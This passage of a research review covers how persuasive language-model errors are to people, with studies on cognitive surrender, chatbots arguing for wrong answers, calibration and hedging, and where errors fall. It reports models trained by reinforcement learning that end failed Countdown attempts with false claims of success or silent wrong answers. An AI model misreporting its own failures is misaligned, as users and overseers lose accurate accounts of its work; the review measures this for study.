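The experiments so far gave everyone the advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people decide whether to consult a chatbot. They used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had access to one based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

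Shaw and Nave found that people who opened the AI chat followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was faulty. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred the minimal scrutiny from people's answers and did not measure how carefully people checked the advice.

The 79.8% covers only the trials on which people chose to open the chat, which were 52.8% of the trials with a faulty answer. Across all trials with a faulty answer, people opened the chat and adopted its wrong answer about 42% of the time. People with more trust in AI opened the chat more often and were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, so the 79.8% would probably be lower if everyone had to read the advice, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

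The figure also includes people who would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. The group without a chatbot got 54.2% of the answers wrong, and the chatbot's faulty answer was the wrong answer that people already find tempting. Someone who had settled on that answer before seeing the chatbot agree would still count as following faulty advice.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both problems. People without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to one got 31.5% right on the faulty trials, whether or not they opened the chat, a loss of 14.3 points. If the chatbot only affected the trials on which they opened it, the loss on those trials was 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. By this estimate, the chatbot turned a correct answer into a wrong one roughly a third of the times people followed its faulty advice.

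The self-selected rate is still the right one for some purposes. A developer may want to know how often people believe its model's errors in daily life, where they also choose whether to ask a chatbot. An evaluator who wants to know how convincing the answers themselves are should assign them to participants at random.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77%, compared with 65% in the group without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers.

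### Paying people to be right

Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, tested whether rewards and feedback help. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The other group got neither. On the trials where people opened the chat, the results were:

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
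|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed faulty advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | −1.00 | −0.81 |

Discriminability (d′) changed the most, rising from 0.31 to 1.22. People became only slightly more cautious in general (c), and they followed correct advice a little more often. Both d′ and c are rough estimates because they are based on trials that people selected themselves.

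People learned something different in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where feedback taught them whether to trust a particular assistant. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right or wrong at random, so its past accuracy didn't help people predict whether its next answer would be right, and they could only improve by examining each answer more carefully. Because the same group received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which of them had this effect. Even with both, people followed more than half of the faulty advice.

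In the second study, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate, but they followed faulty advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%).

### Chatbots against motivated persuaders

Jones and colleagues did not reward anyone for correct answers, and their human advisers had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Each quiz had ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, visual or cognitive illusions, and forecasts. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

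The first experiment had 1,242 participants and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but recruited no new human persuaders. The researchers therefore compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, on the trivia and illusion questions only:

| Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer | Model | Human persuaders |
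|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answers | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Claude, wrong answers | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek, right answers | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek, wrong answers | 34.7% | 28.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than people when arguing for both right and wrong answers, and its lead was larger for wrong answers. DeepSeek had a significant lead only for wrong answers. The two rows on wrong answers cover different questions, so the table doesn't show that Claude misleads people more than DeepSeek. The human persuaders' rate also fell, from 35.4% to 28.2%, when the researchers left out the forecasts.

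Many quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion. Those who took the first quiz alone got 70.2% right. Arguments for the wrong answer lowered this by 15.1 points when they came from Claude and by 7.8 points when they came from a person. Claude's arguments for the right answer also had a larger effect, raising accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 7.8 points for a person's.

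Based on the signal detection formulas, Claude seems to have been more successful at arguing for wrong answers mostly because quiz takers were readier to accept whatever it argued for. Their criterion was −0.55 when paired with Claude and −0.33 when paired with people. Discriminability was nearly the same, at about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with people.

During the quiz, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or some 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Its success in arguing for right answers did not decline significantly. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, while human persuaders' success did not decline for either wrong or right answers.

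Liu and colleagues think that quiz takers noticed the model's errors and began to discount its arguments. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's objections, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no similar drop with human persuaders, which makes it less likely that the drop merely reflects better-informed quiz takers. People may instead have come to recognise the models' style, since both models repeated rhetorical patterns more than the human persuaders did.

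This is more encouraging than what Jones and colleagues found, since their students did not carry their doubts over to the next question. The quiz takers had a financial reason to pay attention, and they answered ten questions with their partner instead of five. Either could explain the difference.

### What readers go by

When people can't tell whether an answer is correct, they may judge it by something else. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) is a qualitative study of this from the University of Aveiro in Portugal. Over three rounds, evaluators rated answers from several unnamed chatbots on tasks from different disciplines. The researchers combined the ratings with the evaluators' comments to see which errors the evaluators missed.

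Fluent language, a coherent structure and plausible-looking citations helped to hide errors. The evaluators also tended to mix up criteria they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, so a well-organised, on-topic answer could get credit for being correct. The evaluators relied more on these surface cues as the tasks became denser and checking took more work.

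The study helps identify cues but can't measure how much each one matters. Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the new forms may have caused some of the shift. To measure the effect of citations, for instance, researchers would have to show people the same wrong answer with and without citations.

Jones and colleagues used another language model to label the tactics in their transcripts, then looked for the ones that succeeded. When a chatbot flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading her were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers accounted for how she had opened the conversation. They caution that this doesn't prove flattery was the cause. GPT-5 used flattery much less than GPT-4.5 and still persuaded most people, so flattery is evidently not necessary. In Liu and colleagues' data, extremely confident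 wording, such as "completely", accounted for a small part of Claude's advantage.

### Which people, under which conditions?

People are harder to talk out of a correct answer when they are more confident in it. Using pooled data from their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. But people were often confident in wrong answers too. In the initial survey, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

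Participants who rated their knowledge of a subject more highly were more often right about it at first, but a chatbot persuaded them just as easily. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so this is weak evidence about professionals. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, the experts, who had experience of the task, also accepted more than half of the planted errors.

Enjoying effortful thinking, which psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a questionnaire, seems to help somewhat more. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, scoring one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between people) was associated with a drop of about 4 points in the chatbot's success. Shaw and Nave found that people with a higher need for cognition or higher scores on a short intelligence test did better when the chatbot was wrong, while people who trusted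 AI more did worse.

Evaluators who publish an error persuasiveness score should therefore report, along with the type of reader, how confident readers were before they saw the answer, whether they chose to ask, whether they learned about earlier errors and what they earned for being right. GPT-4.5 persuaded 89% of unsure students who had received no feedback on its four errors, but only 21% of confident students who had received feedback. Both groups were psychology undergraduates at the same university and the questions came from the same set, yet either group's score would misrepresent the risk for the other.

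A score could still be useful for comparing models if the same model was more convincing in every group. Jones and colleagues used only one model in each experiment, and Liu and colleagues tested their two models on different sets of questions, so neither paper can show whether this is the case.

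## Do models signal when they are likely to be wrong?

Language models often give readers little sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, even when their internal probabilities contain that information. In experiments with three models, people who read the models' explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

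Signalling is a separate measure from error persuasiveness. A model signals its errors if the wording of its answers helps a reader tell likely errors from likely successes, so the measure depends on correct answers as well as wrong ones. A model that writes "I'm not sure" in 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones signals its errors fairly well, but one that writes it in 30% of both doesn't signal them at all. In the fire-exit example, a response that gave 90 centimetres but added "I could not confirm this in the by-laws" would still score zero for accuracy, but the architect's assistant would at least know to look that answer up.

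### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. This invented model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 15 points |

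The model is overconfident at every level. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the differences, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers at level m and N is the total. The result is 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 9 points.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is again the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the model in the table has an AUC of 0.74.

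Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If a model answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and gave every answer 70% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero, but its area under the ROC curve (AUC) would be 0.5, the value for random guessing. Readers would know to expect 30 errors but couldn't use the confidence scores to tell which answers were wrong.

### What readers make of an explanation

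In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured calibration and discrimination for both models and their readers. The calibration gap is the difference between a model's confidence in its answers, based on its internal probabilities, and its readers' confidence in them, which the researchers assess by comparing the two calibration errors. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's probabilities and the readers' estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

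For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true".

They then showed the questions, answers and explanations to 301 adults in the United States, without the probabilities. Each participant saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from school subjects to professional exams. A third model, which the paper calls GPT-4o although its methods section specifies the smaller GPT-4o mini, had answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The last column comes from a later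 experiment, in which the wording matched the model's confidence:

| | Model's probabilities | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
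| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The discrimination gap is similar for all three models. Given one right and one wrong answer, readers of the default explanations would put more confidence in the right one about 59–60% of the time. The calibration gap is large for the two older models but only 2.4 points for GPT-4o mini.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the calibration gap. The researchers balanced the questions across levels of model confidence, so hard questions were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A reader who expected the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The AUC is less affected because it depends on the order of a reader's estimates, not on how high they are.

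Most participants knew little about the subjects themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers. Results might differ for readers who know enough to check an answer.

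### Longer explanations and matched wording

In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in expressed confidence. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the probabilities they actually assigned to their answers. The explanations were long, short, or cut down to a single statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34.

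Readers responded strongly to the expressed confidence. Longer explanations also made them more confident in both right and wrong answers, but did not help them tell the two apart. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, which is no real difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then used the existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They set two confidence thresholds for each model, for example 65% and 75% for GPT-3.5, and kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers had to have seen "not sure" for answers below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" for those between the two, and "sure" for those above the upper threshold. The last column of the table shows the results for these ratings. The calibration error fell for all three models, and the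 AUC rose by between 0.05 and 0.11.

The improvement is probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. The AUC for GPT-3.5's readers, averaged over all the thresholds tried, was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for the default explanations. On the other hand, these readers also saw many mismatched explanations, and readers might learn to pay more attention to a model's wording if it were always reliable.

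The instructions also changed the explanations in ways other than hedging. One explanation for a correct answer, written under the instruction to be unsure, ended by naming a different option as correct, so a reader could have distrusted it because of the contradiction rather than the hedge. But the results were similar when the researchers had the models rewrite their default explanations to express more or less confidence and tested 81 new participants.

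In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Mark Steyvers said developers can train models to help users gauge uncertainty. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they changed the instructions and not the training. Wording matched to the model's confidence also did not lead participants to choose more correct answers themselves, since recognising a doubtful answer doesn't supply a better one. Readers would benefit if they then checked the answer, for example by looking up a by-law or calling a doctor.

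It is still unclear why default explanations hide so much of a model's uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest RLHF as one possible cause, since people tend to prefer detailed explanations. Another possibility is that a model generates its explanation after its answer, so the most probable continuation is one that supports that answer.

### The same phrase from two agents

In *Rel-A.I.*, a study of models that companies have since replaced, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) defined their measure entirely by what people do with an answer. They argued that calibrated wording isn't enough if people react to it in the wrong way.

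Participants played a trivia game with a simulated AI agent. They saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the beginning of the agent's response, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but never the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and got no points for looking it up. The points did not affect their pay. The opening phrases came from nine models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

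In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents on identical questions. One agent mixed certain and moderately certain phrases, and the other mixed moderately certain and uncertain ones:

| How often people relied on the agent | Confident agent | Unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain it's..." and similar | 95.2% | not used |
| "I'm pretty sure it's..." and similar | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| "It could be..." and similar | not used | 9.6% |

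People relied on the same moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the unsure agent used them (54% versus 49% in the paper's text). People apparently judged each phrase against the agent's other phrases. Evaluators therefore can't determine a phrase's effect in isolation, and people may react differently to two models whose wording is equally calibrated.

People also relied on moderate phrases more often for university mathematics (58.5% of the time) than for law (49.6%). A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by less than two percentage points on average.

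Developers may have a commercial reason to keep their models from hedging. Only 39.8% of participants wanted to play with an unsure agent again, compared with 74% for a confident one.

Because participants never saw an answer, the game measures only their reactions to wording. It can't measure how often the wording would have helped them catch an error. That would require real answers from a model, because a model may not hedge when it is wrong.

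### A hedge on every answer

Adding "I may be wrong" to everything a model writes would not improve signalling, because a phrase that appears in every answer doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Like any general warning, it can lower the human false positive rate only by making readers more cautious overall.

Consider a model with 80 correct and 20 wrong answers. Without a hedge, readers accept 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With a hedge, they accept 78% and 40%. The last column shows what happens if the model hedges on only 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the correct ones:

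| | No hedges | Hedge on all 100 | Hedge on 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 8 | 9 |

Hedging every answer stops users from accepting 4 errors but also makes them reject 10 correct answers, whereas hedging selectively prevents 3 accepted errors and loses only 1 correct answer. In signal detection terms, hedging every answer changes the criterion, c (how readily users accept answers), but leaves discriminability, d′ (how well they tell correct answers from errors), at about 1.03. The lower false positive rate is therefore not a real improvement in error persuasiveness.

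Even the extra caution may not last. In Zhou and colleagues' game, people relied more on a moderate phrase when the agent was habitually unsure, which suggests that readers would learn to discount a hedge they see all the time.

### Admitting failure after an attempt

A model can also signal an error after trying to solve a problem, by stating that the attempt failed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects whether models do this, mainly using Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can check every solution, and so could the model, so honest reporting is easier here than on a question about an obscure fact.

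They sorted the endings of failed attempts into three categories:

- open admission, as in "No exact solution turned up in this search"
- a silent ending, where the model gives a wrong expression without comment
- a false claim of success, as when one response declared "Yes!", repeated a sum that came to 10, and then submitted an expression that comes to 15

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples of admitting failure. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not admissions of failure. They repeated this second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

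The average share of failures that the model admitted changed little after reinforcement learning, from 67.7% to 62.8%, with ten runs ending above the starting point and ten below. But individual runs ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. The standard deviation between runs was 3.9 times as large for the admission rate as for the solve rate. A developer comparing the runs by accuracy would have seen little reason to prefer one to another.

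Very small differences in training were enough to cause this. In one test, the researchers kept the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer split up each batch of data, which affects rounding but would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Across six such settings, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%.

This likely happened because the reward did not constrain admission. Feng and colleagues found the same instability in a meaningless habit. They trained the model to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to do so, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly.

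### What an admission is worth to a reader

A second classifier, which separates the three endings, gives these averages for failed attempts, with the range across runs in brackets:

| | 1.5 billion parameters (20 runs) | 7 billion parameters (19 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Open admission | 69% (37–91%) | 52% (4–94%) |
| Silent ending | 14% (0–51%) | 21% (0–46%) |
| False claim of success | 18% (9–28%) | 27% (2–59%) |

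The same classifier found admissions in only 1.5% of the smaller model's correct solutions. A reader who rejected every response with an admission and accepted the rest would therefore have caught 69% of the errors on average and rejected almost none of the correct answers. This is much better than readers could do with the explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment. In the run where the smallest share of errors came with an admission, though, the same reader would have caught only 37% of them.

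Readers also have to notice the admission. The Open Data Institute in the UK, in research described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, points out that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of errors. Feng and colleagues classified the text and did not test how people responded to it.

The main detector searches for admissions using phrases such as "unable to find" and "closest". It agreed with a human reviewer on 80 of 97 examples, and on 44 of 48 endings in a separate blind check. In the first check, it never counted an admission that the reviewer thought was absent. The detector therefore tends to miss admissions that use unusual wording, and some of the variation between runs comes from differences in phrasing. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation between runs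 fell from 18.5 points to 11.3, still more than twice that of the share of puzzles solved.

Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour on failed attempts made admission more consistent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty roughly halved the variation between runs without changing average admission, but the model solved fewer puzzles. For the 7-billion-parameter model, admission rose from 52% to 84% and the model solved slightly more puzzles. Silent endings fell from 21% to 2%, but false claims of success only fell from 27% to 14%, so most of the remaining unadmitted errors were false claims, the kind most likely to mislead.

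All of these models are small compared with the ones behind commercial chatbots. Across eight runs of the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, admission ranged from 6% to 63% by the conservative detector. But its share of solved puzzles also varied, from 30% to 62%, so the contrast between stable accuracy and unstable admission is weaker for this model. Short tests with some other model families, including Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi, did not show the same large variation. The study shows that accuracy can stay stable while admission changes, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

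### Chatbots in daily use

Some recent evidence comes from commercial chatbots, though it is mostly examples. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID. Full Fact's staff annotated the answers by hand and scored them on five criteria. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current.

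TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples of their errors. On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. On August 4, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to August 1, so its figure wrongly included August 1. Readers would have had no reason to doubt such a precise number. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is that answers have the same confident tone whether they are right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet.

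That describes poor signalling, but Full Fact's scores don't measure it directly. One criterion, transparency, combines whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites sources and separates fact from opinion, so a chatbot could do well by citing good sources and never expressing doubt. Full Fact also repeats 22 questions every day, which shows how answers change over time, but not how often chatbots are wrong on the much wider range of questions people ask.

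An answer's appearance might even mislead readers about its accuracy. Forum AI, a start-up that put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, claimed in May 2026 that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. If so, readers who trusted the most polished answers would do worse than if they chose at random. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, so human graders still need to confirm the claim.

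Full Fact's repeated questions could be used for a better test. When it asked which year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others. Researchers could compare the wording of each chatbot's right and wrong answers to the same question, which would rule out differences in difficulty. If readers who saw one answer at a time were no more confident in 2025 than in 2022, the wording would not help them find the error. Inconsistent answers would be a useful warning, as in the safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, but someone who asks only once never sees the inconsistency.

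## Do errors fall where people expect them?

Language models often make errors on questions that people expect them to get right. Models from 2025 and 2026 still fail on some simple tasks, and updates that raise average accuracy also introduce errors on questions that models used to answer correctly. There is less evidence on how well people can predict where a particular model will fail.

This third axis measures how well people can predict, from the questions alone, which ones a model will get right and which it will get wrong. Before people see each answer, an evaluator asks them how likely the model is to answer correctly, then compares their predictions with the results. The AUC can again summarise how well the predictions separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Signalling, in contrast, depends on what readers can tell from the answer itself.

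People's predictions about where errors fall matter because few people have time to check everything, and they are likely to check the answers to questions that look hard. The architect's assistant would probably look up an unusual fire rule, but she wouldn't check how many centimetres there are in 2.4 metres. If the model gets the conversion wrong, that error is more likely to end up in the drawings than one about the fire rule.

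### Ten errors in different places

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, 50 that people consider easy and 50 that they consider hard. Readers check 10% of the answers to easy questions and 80% of those to hard ones, and they always find the error when they check a wrong answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions | 1 | 6 |
| Errors on hard questions | 9 | 4 |
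| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| AUC of people's predictions | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Errors nobody checks | 2.7 | 6.2 |

Model B's readers miss more than twice as many errors, although the models are equally accurate and both groups check 45 answers. If the readers had picked 45 answers at random, they would have missed 5.5 errors from either model, so concentrating on the hard questions is slightly worse than random checking for model B. Readers may still reject an unchecked error because it looks implausible, so the accepted-error rate depends on how convincing the errors are as well as which questions they occur on.

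### Human difficulty and model difficulty

The best-known claim about this mismatch comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, whose *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* appeared in *Nature* in 2024. They looked at three properties:

- difficulty concordance, or whether a model does better on the tasks that people find easier
- task avoidance, or whether it declines a task instead of giving a wrong answer
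- prompting stability, or whether a model does equally well however the user phrases the task

They separately studied human supervision, to see whether people who check a model's output notice its errors.

In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Universitat Politècnica de València's announcement of the study, co-author José Hernández-Orallo describes a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do. Even a partial mismatch can cause trouble, because a model can do better on easy tasks than on hard ones and still fail so many easy ones that people need to check its answers at every level of difficulty.

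A more capable model could become less reliable by declining fewer questions. Suppose an old model answers 30 of 100 hard questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. Its successor answers 55 correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 5. The successor is almost twice as accurate but gives twice as many wrong answers. Human supervision would compensate only if people caught the additional errors. In AlphaGalileo's version of the announcement, co-author Wout Schellaert argues that they don't, because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

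Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make fewer errors on simple tasks. The *Nature* article's title could suggest that larger models make more mistakes of every kind, but its findings are compatible with this result because it uses a different meaning of "reliable". Vendrow and colleagues count errors, whereas the *Nature* article examines whether a user can anticipate, avoid or catch them.

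Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also published dozens of examples from models they could not include in the article, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to show that the problems persisted. The examples show unexpected failures, answers to tasks beyond the model's ability, and sensitivity to how the user phrases a request. The researchers call the examples anecdotal, so we can't tell from them how common such failures were. All of these models date from 2024. Avoidance, at least, has improved in some newer models, judging by their low hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in 2026.

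Several later studies compare human and model difficulty directly. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which has official error rates for a whole national cohort. It introduces a measure of how closely a model's failures follow those rates, independently of its overall score. Giving models more computing time to reason changed which questions they solved as well as how many, and how closely their failures matched human difficulty varied between model families. One weakness is that the researchers converted the questions to a short-answer format, while the human error rates come from the original, partly multiple-choice exam.

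*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that difficulty for people and difficulty for models differ more as models become better at reasoning. When models reasoned at greater length, the length of their output tracked how hard a question was for people more closely than how likely the model was to fail. A user who treated long reasoning as a warning would therefore mostly check the questions that people find hard, which she might have checked anyway.

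*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well models mark pupils' short written answers, also found no reliable link between how much human markers disagreed on a question and how badly models marked it. Some questions that people marked consistently were hard for models, particularly when the model had to work out the meaning of a child's messy writing.

These studies measure what people find difficult, which may differ from what they expect a model to get wrong. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know that it can recite obscure tax rules but miscounts letters. To find out how well people predict a model's failures, researchers have to ask people. Asking another model instead is unlikely to work, because models estimate even human difficulty poorly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of question difficulty had a rank correlation of only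 0.34 with students' results, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

### Failures on simple questions

Errors on very easy questions are the clearest candidates for unexpected errors, but a faulty answer key can make a correct answer look like one. To address this, Vendrow and colleagues built "platinum benchmarks", cleaned versions of older tests on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory.

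Researchers tested 24 models available in January 2025. The best, OpenAI's o1 with a high reasoning setting, got 0.75% of answers wrong on average across the text-based categories. The worst, Mistral Small, got 11.09% wrong. Most models solved nearly all one-step arithmetic problems, but almost every model made at least one mistake on almost every other test. On 274 school maths problems from GSM8K, o1 made two mistakes. On 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to, it made five and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made 22.

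One pronoun question describes a person who couldn't find a spoon and stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee. Someone who knew that the same models could answer graduate-level science questions would be unlikely to think of checking this.

Some failures followed a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first event over 85% of the time, even though other models had no trouble with these questions. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. In one problem it correctly calculated that 4,422 pupils with six seats per bus need 737 buses, then added another bus because "we can't have a fraction of a bus". It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems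 where the right answer was a prime number. Rounding up is usually correct in bus problems, so this error is probably quite convincing as well as unexpected.

The cleaned tests may still contain some faulty questions, because Vendrow and colleagues did not inspect those where every model's answer matched the key. Each test has only 100 to 274 questions, so a perfect score can't rule out an error rate of around 1%. And although most people would call these questions easy, nobody asked users whether they expected the models to fail on them.

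Later models still have this problem. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, tested models that reason at length before they answer. One of its datasets consists of well-known puzzles altered to make the solution trivial. The models did very well on the original puzzles but tended to fail on the trivial versions, often because they reproduced parts of the solution they had memorised. A user who saw a model solve the hard version would reasonably expect it to solve the easy one.

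*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, everyday questions with a hidden catch. For example, someone who wants to wash a car can't leave it at home and walk to the car wash. The naturalness of a question's phrasing was almost uncorrelated with its difficulty for the models (−0.06), so users could not have relied on odd wording to spot the hard questions. The weaker open-weight models tended to fail on the same questions, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the most unusual pattern of failures. Knowing one model's weak spots may therefore be of little help in predicting another's.

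### What one answer suggests about another

People form expectations of a model partly by watching it work. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how seeing a model's answer to one question changes what people expect on other questions. The paper calls this the human generalization function.

An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same questions, but people choose what to use a model for, and they adjust that choice after seeing it succeed or fail. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But if its user concludes that it can do all mathematics, she will also give it single-variable problems, while the first model's user sticks to arithmetic. The second model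 then gets a larger share of its tasks wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one is at least as good on every question, provided neither gets everything right or everything wrong.

To measure people's generalizations, the researchers recruited participants through the survey site Prolific. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and ranged from law to tracking the positions of players in a football match.

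In a pilot, most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has little bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and mostly showed participants those pairs. They repeated this over seven stages and collected 18,972 examples.

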